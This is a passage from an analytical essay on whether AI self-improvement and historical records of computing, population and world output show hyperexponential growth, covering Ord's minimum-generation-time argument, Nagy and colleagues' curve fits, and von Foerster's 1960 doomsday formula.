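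That estimate assumes that training runs get shorter gradually, well before AI takes over all the research. A sudden takeover would leave less time to shorten them. In one of Forethought's spreadsheet scenarios, software efficiency becomes infinite after 5 months without retraining, after 10 months with retraining if the initial run takes 30 days, and after 16 months if it takes 100 days. The spreadsheets leave out improvements that need no retraining, such as better prompting or fine-tuning, which could make progress faster. But they also treat retraining as a continuous process with no minimum length. If retraining has a minimum length, Ord's theorem rules out the infinity.

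A minimum cycle length seems hard to avoid. AI can speed up design, coding and the analysis of results, and robots might shorten construction. But each update in a training run depends on the last, so extra chips shorten the run only up to a point. New systems also need testing, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on self-improving AI, lists rising validation costs among the possible constraints on long-term growth. Chip production involves physical processes that take time however good the design is. Ord expects every kind of cycle to run into some such constraint, even after AI has shortened it by a large factor.

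Improvement cycles may already be getting shorter, though the evidence is indirect. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, partly attributes its recent progress and faster releases to AI that helps build its successors. However, release dates are only a loose guide to the time between model generations, since a company can get several releases from one pretraining run.

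### From human speed to machine speed

If generation time has a minimum, hyperexponential growth may be a passing phase. Ord describes a plausible sequence:

1. People do all the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more of the work, and generation times fall. The growth rate keeps rising, so growth is hyperexponential.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
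4. Capability approaches some ceiling, and the curve flattens into a plateau.

The sequence assumes that each round improves capability by a fixed percentage. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth would become linear once the rounds stopped getting shorter.

The end of the hyperexponential phase might be hard to see coming. Suppose that each round raises capability by 50% and takes 10% less time than the one before, starting at 12 months, with a minimum of one month. Rounds reach the minimum length after about 24 rounds, or a little over nine years, and by then capability has risen almost 17,000-fold. A forecaster who extrapolated the trend at that point would predict a singularity in less than ten months, but capability would instead grow exponentially, by about 130-fold a year.

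AI's share of the work seems to be rising fast. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's report that, as of August 2026, AI completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. A larger share doesn't necessarily mean shorter rounds, because AI might do tasks that weren't delaying anything, or the company might use the time saved to attempt more ambitious projects. The rise therefore may not be the start of the hyperexponential phase, even though it looks like it.

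The maximum rate of machine-speed growth is very uncertain. Forethought suggests a theoretical limit of about 100 times the recent pace, at which effective training compute would double roughly every day instead of every three months. It adds that technical limits, human bottlenecks or nearing physical limits early could keep the actual maximum lower.

### What measurements can settle

Ord's theorem concerns infinitely many rounds, but we can observe only finitely many. Generation times of 12, 10.8 and 9.7 months are compatible with a steady decline to zero and also with a minimum of nine months. Jafari and colleagues are more optimistic about measurement, and would use their estimates of r from logged data to certify that runaway growth can't happen, or to shut systems down when it might. Ord agrees that an r above 1 over some range is evidence for an explosion and an r below 1 is evidence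 against one, but he considers this evidence limited because it covers only the levels already reached.

Measurements of generation time would still be useful. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report it, especially for pretraining and for the later stage in which models practise tasks with checkable answers. These reports could show whether progress is speeding up because generations are getting shorter, and which steps have stopped getting shorter, which would help indicate the minimum generation time.

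For most practical purposes, how fast growth becomes and how long it stays that fast matter more than whether its equation has a singularity. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that frictions in finite natural systems typically slow growth well before a singularity, producing an S-curve. They add that nobody knows where those frictions would begin to slow automated AI research.

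Even self-limiting feedback can have a large effect. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models feedback with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. When the number is above 1, small improvements amplify themselves. In the model's simulations, feedback that stays below 1 still makes AI reach two capability thresholds earlier. Strong feedback shortens the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, even though the growing difficulty of progress near the frontier eventually pushes the number back below 1.

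Rapid progress doesn't require hyperexponential growth. Ord imagines that AI makes research ten times as fast, so that capability follows A(10t) instead of A(t). The curve keeps its shape, but each year brings as much progress as ten years would have at the old pace.

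## Records of computer performance and installed capacity

The historical record for computing hardware goes back more than a century. It can show whether computing has grown hyperexponentially, with shrinking doubling times, and if so, how much they shrank and for how long.

### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and expected this to continue for at least ten years. In 1975 he made his only revision, lengthening the doubling time to two years. According to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023), transistor counts have kept close to that two-year pace for more than half a century. Moore's law in this original sense is good evidence for exponential growth, but it provides no evidence that growth has been faster than exponential.

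Moore's law covers a single technology, the integrated circuit. If each new technology improves faster than the one it replaces, the acceleration will appear only in a record that spans several technologies.

### Six measures that outpaced an exponential

*Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) presents the strongest statistical case for hyperexponential progress in hardware, using data that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee published in 2006. Koh and Magee measured what a technology does for its user, regardless of the device inside, so a mechanical calculator and a supercomputer can appear on the same curve.

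| Function | Performance | Performance per dollar | Technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | megabits per cubic centimetre | megabits per dollar | punch cards, magnetic tape, magnetic disks, optical disks |
| Transmission | kilobits per second | kilobits per second, per kilometre and dollar | single, coaxial and optical cables |
| Calculation | million instructions per second (MIPS) | MIPS per dollar | mechanical calculators, then computers with vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits |

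Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century, and all prices are in 2004 dollars.

Nagy and colleagues kept only record-setting machines, those that outperformed every earlier machine. Nobody has a complete list of old computers, but a series of records requires only the best machine of each period. However, a record can result from a big budget as much as from better technology. This matters most for raw MIPS, because a rich buyer can connect thousands of processors.

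Koh and Magee had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each measure, which assumes exponential growth. Their method also assumes that each record's distance from the line is independent of the others. Nagy and colleagues found that neither assumption held. The trends curved upwards, and records close in time tended to lie on the same side of the line. Such records provide less information than the same number of independent ones, so an analysis that ignores the correlation will understate the uncertainty. The model Nagy and colleagues used allows for a correlation between the errors of two records that decays exponentially as the time between them increases.

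For the trend itself, they used a curve based on the Box-Cox transformation, a standard statistical tool:

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

Here y is performance, α and β set the level and pace, and λ (lambda) sets the shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. Growth is slower than exponential if λ is positive and hyperbolic if λ is negative. Differentiating gives dy/dt = βy^(1−λ), the power-law equation found in many models of self-improvement. The returns exponent r in those models equals 1 − λ, so estimating λ from old machines also gives an estimate of r.

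The curve also implies that the doubling time changes linearly, by λ ln 2 years per year. If λ were −0.1, for example, the doubling time would shrink by about 25 days every year, so a doubling time of seven years would reach zero after a century.

The estimated λ was statistically significantly below zero in all six series. Nagy and colleagues therefore rejected plain exponential growth for all of them. They could not reject hyperexponential growth for any series.

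The fitted curves also have singularity dates, but the uncertainties were far too large for the dates to mean much. For example, if performance currently doubles every 18 months, the curve becomes infinite in 22 years if λ is −0.1, in 43 years if it is −0.05, and in 108 years if it is −0.02. Data that clearly rule out λ = 0 may still be consistent with all three values.

In the essay *The singularity as a phase transition* (2011), three of the researchers, Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales, discussed what such a date would mean. Like Sandberg, they took the infinity as a sign that something else must take over before that date. They therefore saw a hyperbolic record as a reason to doubt that the trend can last.

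The 2011 paper also offers a possible explanation of the curve, in which an innovation has many requirements and arrives when the last is complete. If there are enough requirements, and they are roughly independent, the arrival date follows one of three distributions from extreme-value theory. Nagy and colleagues then assume that unit cost equals −ln F(t), where F(t) is the probability that the innovation has arrived by time t. One distribution leads to growth that is slower than exponential, one to exponential growth and one to hyperbolic growth. But the hyperbolic case needs a latest possible date, by which every requirement is certain to be complete and cost has fallen to zero. The derivation gives no independent reason to believe that such a date exists.

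### One smooth acceleration or a few breaks

Rejecting the exponential leaves many other curves. Nagy and colleagues compared the hyperbola with Kurzweil's double exponential and with two ordinary exponentials joined at a break. They scored each fit with the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

where k is the number of parameters, n is the number of data points and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve. A lower score is better, and the first term penalises curves that fit well only because they are more flexible. The simple exponential has four parameters, the hyperbola and the double exponential have five each, and the joined exponentials have six.

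Despite their larger penalty, the joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six measures, all except kilobits per second. The hyperbola scored better than the double exponential on four of the six. All these differences were too small to support a ranking. The curves lay close together within the period of the data, but their extrapolations diverged widely.

The joined exponentials perform well, which weakens the case for citing the paper as proof of hyperexponential growth. In that model, the doubling time is constant, drops once, and is then constant again. Such growth is superexponential only in the loose sense, and the model does not imply that it will speed up again.

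In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computers had improved on manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. He found one major break in the trend, around the Second World War. In an earlier version of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), he put the gain over the whole century before the war at perhaps tenfold, or a doubling about every 30 years. In a 2001 version with the same title, he found average growth of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, or a doubling every 19 months.

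If growth accelerated smoothly, the acceleration should also be visible after the break. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* describes an extension to 2014 of Koh and Magee's series for MIPS per dollar. Its figures imply a doubling time of about 1.7 years from 1940 to 2000 and 1.2 years from 2000 to 2014. This further acceleration was much smaller than the earlier drop in doubling time from 30 years to less than two. Most of the evidence against a plain exponential in this series may come from a single change, when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones and calculation by hand.

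The computer scientist Jim Gray divided the same history into three successive growth curves in his 1999 lecture *What Next?*. In the first, performance for a given price doubled every seven years from 1890 to 1960. In the second, it doubled every 2.3 years from 1955 to 1985. Gray's first curve continues through the Second World War, where Nordhaus places the only major break.

The investor Steve Jurvetson had warned Nagy and colleagues that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". They responded by letting an algorithm place the break where it fitted best, but they still had to choose how many breaks to allow. They concede that a model with two trends gives no reason to rule out a third, so it is likely to forecast badly. They also declined to treat their breakpoints as technological revolutions.

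Their test probably overstates the significance of the break, since the ordinary version of such a test doesn't account for being able to put the break anywhere. But their rejection of the exponential also rests on the estimates of λ, which don't involve a break.

More than one growth curve also fits the telecommunications data. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* tracks bandwidth multiplied by distance from 1840 to 2015 and finds that a double exponential fits well. Agrawal, who compiled the data, divided them into two exponential periods. If progress before optical fibre was exponential, fibre delivered 27 years of progress at once. The same jump would represent fewer years of progress on a double exponential, because the growth rate was already rising.

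### What happened to the doubling times

The best way to choose between these curves is to test them on data not used to fit them. Nagy and colleagues made the same point, calling their own fits to past data an unreliable guide to the future.

In an early check from 2014, *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber found that computations per dollar were still improving exponentially but several other measures had slowed. Processor clock speeds stopped improving exponentially in 2004, although chips with several cores kept transistor counts rising. Memory capacity per dollar was growing more slowly for both main types of memory chip. Hard-disk prices had fallen exponentially for about 30 years until October 2011, when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories. Prices rose for a while and were then fairly flat.

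Memory chips are the clearest case of doubling times getting longer. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser and Rieber quote, the capacity of DRAM chips, which most computers use as main memory, quadrupled every three years for two decades. From 1998 it doubled only every two years, and from 2006 to 2010 it doubled only once.

Epoch AI compiled a dataset of more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that the performance of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, while their hardware cost and power needs doubled. Performance per dollar and performance per watt therefore each improved by only about 25% a year, doubling roughly every three years.

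| Measure | Earlier doubling time | Later doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors on a chip | 2 years, from 1975 | still about 2 years |
| Computations per dollar | 1.7 years (1940–2000), 1.2 years (2000–2014) | about 3 years (leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025) |
| Computations per joule | about 1.5 years, over six decades | about 3 years (leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025) |
| Capacity of a DRAM chip | 1.5 years, until 1998 | 2 years, then 4 years (2006–2010) |

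The earlier energy figure comes from Our World in Data, which reports that the energy needed for a computation halved every year and a half.

These comparisons are rough because the older series count instructions on general-purpose processors, whereas the newer ones count arithmetic on specialised chips, and because the cost of a whole supercomputer includes more than its processors. Data for 2026 suggest somewhat faster progress in energy efficiency. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The record for power capacity has doubled every ten months, so computation per watt at these sites has grown by roughly 40% a year, doubling about every two years, which is still slower than the old trend.

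Doubling times did not generally keep shrinking. Performance per dollar kept accelerating for some years after Koh and Magee published their data, as a hyperbola would predict, and its doubling time in that period was 1.2 years. Later estimates of the doubling time are well above that. Two or more joined exponentials can fit this lengthening if another break is added, but a hyperbola cannot.

The forum post *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* argues against relying on recent estimates. Its author has updated Kurzweil's chart of computation per dollar and finds that the trend from 1900 continued essentially unabated to 2023. If so, a doubling time of two to three years might only reflect the short period analysts chose. Short periods can mislead, since a slow decade may be followed by a fast one, but the chart covers so many factors of ten that a decade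 of slower progress barely shows on it. The chart is therefore stronger evidence that progress has been enormous than that doubling times are still shrinking.

### The world's installed capacity

The performance of the best machine is a poor measure of the world's total computing capacity. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López (2011) estimated total capacity for 1986 to 2007 by adding up the capacity of 60 kinds of analogue and digital technology. By 2007 the world could store 2.9 × 10^20 bytes and communicate almost 2 × 10^21 bytes a year, assuming the best available compression, and its general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second.

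General-purpose computing capacity grew by 58% a year, doubling every 18 months. Two-way telecommunication capacity grew by 28% a year and storage capacity by 23%, so they took about three years to double. Applying the growth rate of computing to "information processing" as a whole would have overstated the growth of telecommunication and storage.

Annual averages like these do not show whether growth accelerated. The essay *Halfway to the Singularity* gives growth factors, apparently from the same study, for three seven-year periods: 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold from 1993 to 2000, and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007. Multiplied together, these give growth of more than 400,000-fold, while 58% a year over the same 21 years gives only about 15,000-fold. The factors must therefore cover more than general-purpose computers, probably including special-purpose processors such as graphics chips.

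The implied doubling time shortens from 15.6 months to 13.2 and then to 12.0. Growth is hyperexponential over these three periods, but three are far too few to identify the curve. The essay projects the trend to the mid-2040s, when the world would produce 10^35 operations per second of new capacity each year, and concludes that actual production can't keep up with the trend.

The most detailed estimates for recent years cover only AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts each chip as its peak rate of 8-bit operations divided by that of an Nvidia H100, so a Google chip with 2.3 times the H100's peak rate counts as 2.3 H100s. The estimates cover the five largest designers and include chips that may not be running yet. They don't deduct retired chips, but growth has been so fast that this hardly affects the totals. In most of the 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the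 lower bound.

By this measure, Epoch AI finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, with Nvidia chips making up over 60% of it. The total tripled in 2025. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, by Jason Li, gives growth of 2.6 times for the latest year. The corresponding doubling times are 7.0, 7.6 and 8.7 months, so capacity has been growing extremely fast but not hyperexponentially. New additions show a similar pattern. Epoch AI sees some evidence that their growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may be a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips begin to count.

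Li's headline figure is for a different quantity, the capacity to run AI agents. That capacity grew almost twice as much as raw computing capacity in the same year. Switching from the older measure to the newer one halfway through a chart could by itself make growth appear to accelerate.

The current total is less certain than its growth rate. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that more than 60 large data centres have a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the AI computing power deployed worldwide. Some of these centres were still under construction in July. Taken literally, the estimate implies a world total of about 44 million, nearly three times the roughly 15 million that Epoch AI had counted in January. That increase would be much faster than the growth in chip sales. Perhaps the 27% refers only to the centres already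 operating, which would make the total lower.

These figures cover only AI chips, the fastest-growing part of world computing, while Hilbert and López's study covered far more kinds of machine. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that the doubling time for world computing has fallen from 12 months to less than nine.

The growth of total computing capacity can accelerate for a while even if each part grows at a constant rate, because the fastest-growing part makes up more of the total each year. If AI chips provide 1% of the world's computing capacity and their capacity triples every year while the rest grows by 25% a year, the total initially grows by 27% a year. Just over five years later, AI chips provide half of the total, which is then growing by 113% a year. The total's doubling time shrinks for about a decade, until its growth rate levels off near 200% a year.

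### How much of the growth is spending

The computing capacity that buyers add in a year equals their spending multiplied by the performance they get per dollar, so the growth factors multiply too. For the leading AI supercomputers, capacity grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, as spending doubled and performance per dollar rose by a factor of 1.25.

The next table applies the same calculation to the surge of 2023, using Epoch AI's quarterly estimates for Nvidia's AI chips to compare each third quarter with the one a year earlier.

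| Year to the third quarter of | Capacity added | Spending | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | × 4.6 | × 3.4 | × 1.38 |
| 2024 | × 2.4 | × 2.5 | × 0.97 |

In the first year, most of the growth came from spending. The rest came from better performance per dollar, as buyers switched from the A100, which cost about $12,000, to the H100, which cost about $25,000 but was more than three times as fast. In the second year, spending accounted for all of the growth. Buyers had no newer chip to switch to on a large scale, and they spent some of the money on the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market with less than a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Epoch AI assumes a fixed price for each model in these quarters, so the figures leave out any discounts.

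Nvidia's accounts show that growth in its revenue from computing products for data centres has slowed. Epoch AI lists this revenue as $11.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, $38.9 billion in the next and $102.3 billion in the one after that, so it multiplied by 3.4 and then by 2.6. In the first three quarters of the following year, it was $111.0 billion, an annual pace about 45% above the previous year's total.

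A made-up example shows how closely such a surge can resemble hyperexponential growth while it builds. In it, performance per dollar improves by a steady 30% a year, and only the growth rate of spending changes.

| Year | Growth in spending | Growth in capacity added | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | × 1.43 | 23 |
| 2 | 30% | × 1.69 | 16 |
| 3 | 60% | × 2.08 | 11 |
| 4 | 100% | × 2.60 | 9 |
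| 5 | 60% | × 2.08 | 11 |
| 6 | 30% | × 1.69 | 16 |
| 7 | 10% | × 1.43 | 23 |
| 8 | 3% | × 1.34 | 28 |

After year 4, a forecaster could follow the curve in Nagy and colleagues' study and extend the shrinking doubling times in a straight line, which would reach zero in less than two years. The technology would not justify this forecast. If spending on computing started at 0.1% of world output, and output grew by 3% a year, the whole surge would raise spending to only about 0.9% of output.

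A surge can last much longer than this one. Kurzweil's double exponential depends on resources that keep growing exponentially, and society could in principle devote far more than 1% of its output to computing. But that share must stay well below 100%, since people also need food and housing. World output is roughly $110 trillion a year, and if Nvidia's computing revenue had kept growing by a factor of 2.6 a year from $102.3 billion, it would have exceeded that in about seven and a half years.

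Financing may become a constraint much earlier. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, or grown a little under 60% a year. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies can cover a shortfall by borrowing, issuing shares or running down their savings, but lenders and shareholders will provide money only if they expect a return.

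Once the share of output stops rising, spending can grow only as fast as the economy. If the economy grows by 3% a year and performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, the capacity added each year grows by about 34%, as in the last row of the example. Growth could then be hyperexponential only if the rate of economic growth or the rate of improvement in performance per dollar kept rising.

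## Older extrapolations that can now be checked

Hardware records cover little more than a century, and there have been only a few years to test the newest trends. Estimates of the world's population and economic output cover thousands of years, and some researchers extrapolated them long enough ago that their forecasts can now be checked. In the most famous of these forecasts, population becomes infinite on 13 November 2026.

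### The doomsday formula

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an article in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this curve to them:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The curve is very nearly the textbook hyperbola, with a returns exponent r of 2.01. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve.

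The exact day was a joke: the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the calculated date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Even that margin assumes that the fitted type of curve is right and that the errors in the estimates are independent. The web page *End of the world in 2026?* suggests trying an exponent of 1.17 and a singularity around 2100, which also fits reasonably well.

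Von Foerster and his colleagues justified their confidence by calculating that Charlemagne, using the evidence of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also pointed out that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last data point. That is true in years, but the extrapolation covered infinitely many doublings, while the population had doubled only about four times in the two thousand years of data.

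The table compares the formula with later counts. The actual figures up to 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993), and those after 1990 are United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| Start of 2026 | 206 | 8.3 |

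The 1960 formula for world population gave about two trillion people for a month before its doomsday of November 13, 2026. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, put the actual population at around 8.3 billion, a figure the formula gave for 2004.

For three decades, though, the forecast did well. The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that it would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", according to a *Science* report quoted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). But in 1987 Umpleby published "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in *Science*. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to doomsday.

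By then the growth rate had long since diverged from the formula. Growth was fastest in the 1960s, when the population grew by 2.0% a year and the formula implied 1.6%. In the 1980s it grew by 1.8% a year, while the formula implied 2.4%. The total stayed above the forecast for so long only because the earlier, faster growth had put it ahead. Anyone who judged the forecast by the total would have noticed the failure only in the mid-1990s, almost thirty years after the growth rate stopped rising.

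Demographers objected at the time that a population can't double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. This minimum generation time does rule out the formula's infinite population, but the formula's doubling time fell below nine months only in May 2025, when its population was already about fifteen times too high. Actual growth had stopped accelerating more than half a century earlier, for a different reason.

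### Why population growth accelerated

Animal populations usually grow more slowly as they get larger, because the animals compete for food. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that because people communicate, a larger human population can cooperate more effectively against nature and so grow even faster.

Kremer turned this into an economic model. Output Y depends on the level of technology A and the population p, with the amount of land fixed:

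Y = Ap^α

The exponent α is below 1, because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per person is therefore Ap^(α−1), which falls as the population grows. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumed that the population rises when income is above some level ȳ and falls when income is below it. If it adjusts immediately, then

p = (A/ȳ)^(1/(1−α))

Better technology therefore leads to more people instead of richer ones. With α = 2/3, doubling A makes the population eight times larger.

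The other half of the loop runs from people to technology. An invention costs the same to make however many people end up using it, and twice as many people include twice as many potential inventors. If each person contributes equally, technology grows at the proportional rate gp, where g is research productivity per person. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so

dp/dt = (g/(1−α))p²

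This is the power law with r = 2, which is almost exactly what von Foerster and his colleagues had found by fitting a curve.

Growth is hyperbolic even if each person adds only a fixed absolute amount to A. A given number of inventors then raises technology by an ever smaller percentage, but the growing number of people makes up for this. With α = 2/3, r is about 1.67.

Kremer tested the model on 37 population estimates going back a million years. The yearly growth rate was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, close to the 0.55 that the 1960 formula implies. If technology had advanced at a pace unrelated to population, this relationship would not have appeared.

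Two quantities that both rise over time can be correlated without one causing the other. Kremer therefore also compared societies that had no contact with one another after the last ice age, such as those of the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Those that started with larger populations had faster technological change and population growth. There are only a handful of such cases, but they support the mechanism in a way that another good fit to the world total would not.

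### What broke the feedback

The simple model assumes that population responds to technology immediately. But people can have children only so fast, while the model's technology grows faster and faster. Eventually population growth can't keep up, and income per person starts to rise. Kremer notes that growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century.

Higher income at first means that more children survive, but at high levels it goes with smaller families. Kremer lists several possible reasons, including longer education and the value of parents' time, which rises with wages. In this account, the feedback became strong enough to raise income past the level at which population growth is highest, and further progress then slowed population growth instead of speeding it up.

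Kremer already knew that population growth had slowed, so the fuller model explains the break after the fact rather than predicting it. The explanation also leaves out a good deal. For *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern went through von Foerster's papers and found a letter that a woman in Nova Scotia had sent in November 1960. She wrote that women had no real choice about pregnancy, and that overpopulation would soon be under control if they could have only the children they wanted. Her letter has held up better as a forecast than the formula. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. According to the abstract of *The demographic future that we do not know about* (Goujon, 2025), about two-thirds of the world's people live in countries where fertility is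 below replacement level.

Population growth slowed because of the link between output and births. A shortage of food or space can't explain the timing, because the slowdown started when there were between three and four billion people, and the world has since added more than four billion.

Von Foerster and his colleagues had recommended something like this. In their article, they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculated that it would have to cut the birth rate to about half its 1960 level. Rocha, who discussed the article with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's “doomsday” equation* (2026) that it was tongue-in-cheek, and that its larger point was that self-regulating systems can't be predicted by extrapolating from past data. This is a fair defence of the researchers but not of their method, since nothing in the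 24 data points indicated when the regulation would begin.

The break also ends hyperbolic growth in technology. If each inventor raises technology by a fixed percentage, a constant population produces exponential growth. If progress gets harder as technology advances, a constant population produces slower than exponential growth, and steady exponential growth requires a population that keeps growing.

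### Rival readings of world output

Economists have also estimated gross world product, the total output of the world economy, for most of human history. Its growth has sped up enormously, but it is less clear whether the acceleration was smooth or came in jumps.

The economist Robin Hanson argued in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) that economic growth speeds up in jumps. He divided history into three eras of exponential growth, with output doubling every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. The last figure is a parameter of his fitted model, and the world economy has never grown that fast for long. Its most recent doubling took 19 years, from 2000 to 2019.

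Output grew about 250 times as fast in the second era as in the first, and about 140 times as fast in the third as in the second. If a fourth era brought a similar jump, output would double every nine to sixteen days. Two jumps are very little to generalise from, and Hanson called the suggestion weak. His approach also contains a hyperbola. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability of long-term changes in the growth rate* that an endless series of such eras would lead to a singularity, even though growth within each era is exponential.

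Roodman's own model is smooth. It makes the growth rate of output Y equal to

sY^B + δ + random shocks

where s and B are constants and δ allows for steady depreciation or appreciation. The shocks stand for events such as epidemics, which could have delayed or advanced the whole of history. Using estimates back to 10,000 BCE, Roodman found B = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. That corresponds to an r of 1.55, so each doubling should take about two-thirds as long as the one before.

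In the fitted model's median case, output becomes infinite in 2047. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, by a colleague of Roodman's, adds that the model gives a 50% chance of annual growth of at least 30% by 2043. If the equation is correct, the probability that output never explodes is about 10^−69, but the chance that the equation is wrong is far larger. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, which would break the laws of physics. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

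His argument for taking it seriously is theoretical. In standard growth models, steady growth almost never happens if output feeds back into every input, including people and technology. Economists usually produce steady growth in their models by assuming that some input grows at a fixed rate. Acceleration is therefore easier to explain than the growth of American output per person, which has been roughly constant at 1.7% a year since 1820.

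On a smooth curve with Roodman's B and a singularity in 2047, world output would have grown by about 70% between 2019 and 2026. It actually grew by roughly 20%, and the pandemic accounts for only part of the gap. Growth had also slowed before Roodman built the model. He relies on estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison, in which world output grew by almost 5% a year from 1950 to 1973 and more slowly afterwards. Hanson's eras fit this lack of acceleration better, although output hasn't come close to doubling every 6.3 years.

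Data from the distant past are too poor to give either reading much support. Roodman cites margins of error for world population of 25% in 1700, 75% in the year 1 and 100% in 10,000 BCE. The estimates also aren't independent, since scholars have copied and adjusted one another's figures for decades. One estimate that Hanson preferred, of half a million people living between 500,000 and a million years ago, seems to contain an arithmetic error. Roodman multiplied the area by the population density given in the original paper and got almost ten million.

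Figures for income are weaker still. Roodman assumes $400 per person per year for 10,000 BCE and earlier. For dates before 1500 where he has population estimates but no income estimates, he assumes income rose and fell with population. In his series, income therefore drops slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death made the surviving Europeans richer. Tying income to population could easily make growth look smoother than it was.

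The results also depend on which data are used. When Kremer replaced his 37 population estimates with 11 evenly spaced ones, the estimated effect of an additional billion people on the growth rate rose from 0.52 to 1.11 percentage points. The broad claim still holds, because growth is much faster now than it was in 5000 BCE by any plausible estimate. But telling a hyperbola from a few exponential eras requires knowing how growth changed within the farming era, and the numbers for that period are largely guesses. Growth could also be double exponential, and Roodman notes that an earlier model by Ronald Lee, which also links population and technology, produces this pattern.

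### Lists of milestones

Some forecasters have tried to measure the pace of change by listing the major turning points of history and looking at the gaps between them. The physicist Theodore Modis did this in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). He merged more than a dozen lists from different sources into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet.

Modis turned a list of dates into a curve by defining a milestone's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assuming that all 28 milestones were equally important. Under this assumption, a milestone followed by another in half the usual time must have added twice as much complexity. The gaps shrink from billions of years to decades, so complexity rises steeply. Modis favoured a logistic curve with its midpoint close to the present, which would mean that the pace of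 change is at its peak and about to fall.

Kurzweil plotted the same lists in *The Singularity Is Near* and concluded that change was still accelerating. The early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so the disagreement depends on the last few milestones. Their importance is the hardest to judge because nobody has yet seen their long-term consequences.

Critics object that the acceleration may come from how the events on the lists are chosen. People remember recent events in more detail, so a list might include both the transistor and the internet while treating thousands of years of stone tools as one step. Suppose authors name about three events from between 10 and 100 years ago, three from between 100 and 1,000 years ago, and so on. The gaps between events then shrink in proportion to their age, and the trend points to a singularity at the time of writing, whatever happened in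 history. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that such a chart would have shown an imminent singularity at any earlier date too.

Kurzweil's defence is that the lists came from many different people, which guards against one author's preferences but not against a bias that everyone shares. A fairer test would compare lists written in 1800 or 1900 with modern ones, or fix the criteria for a milestone before looking at the dates. Without such a test, the milestones are poor evidence for either curve. The population record is much better evidence, because it measures something that existed independently of the people who later wrote about it.

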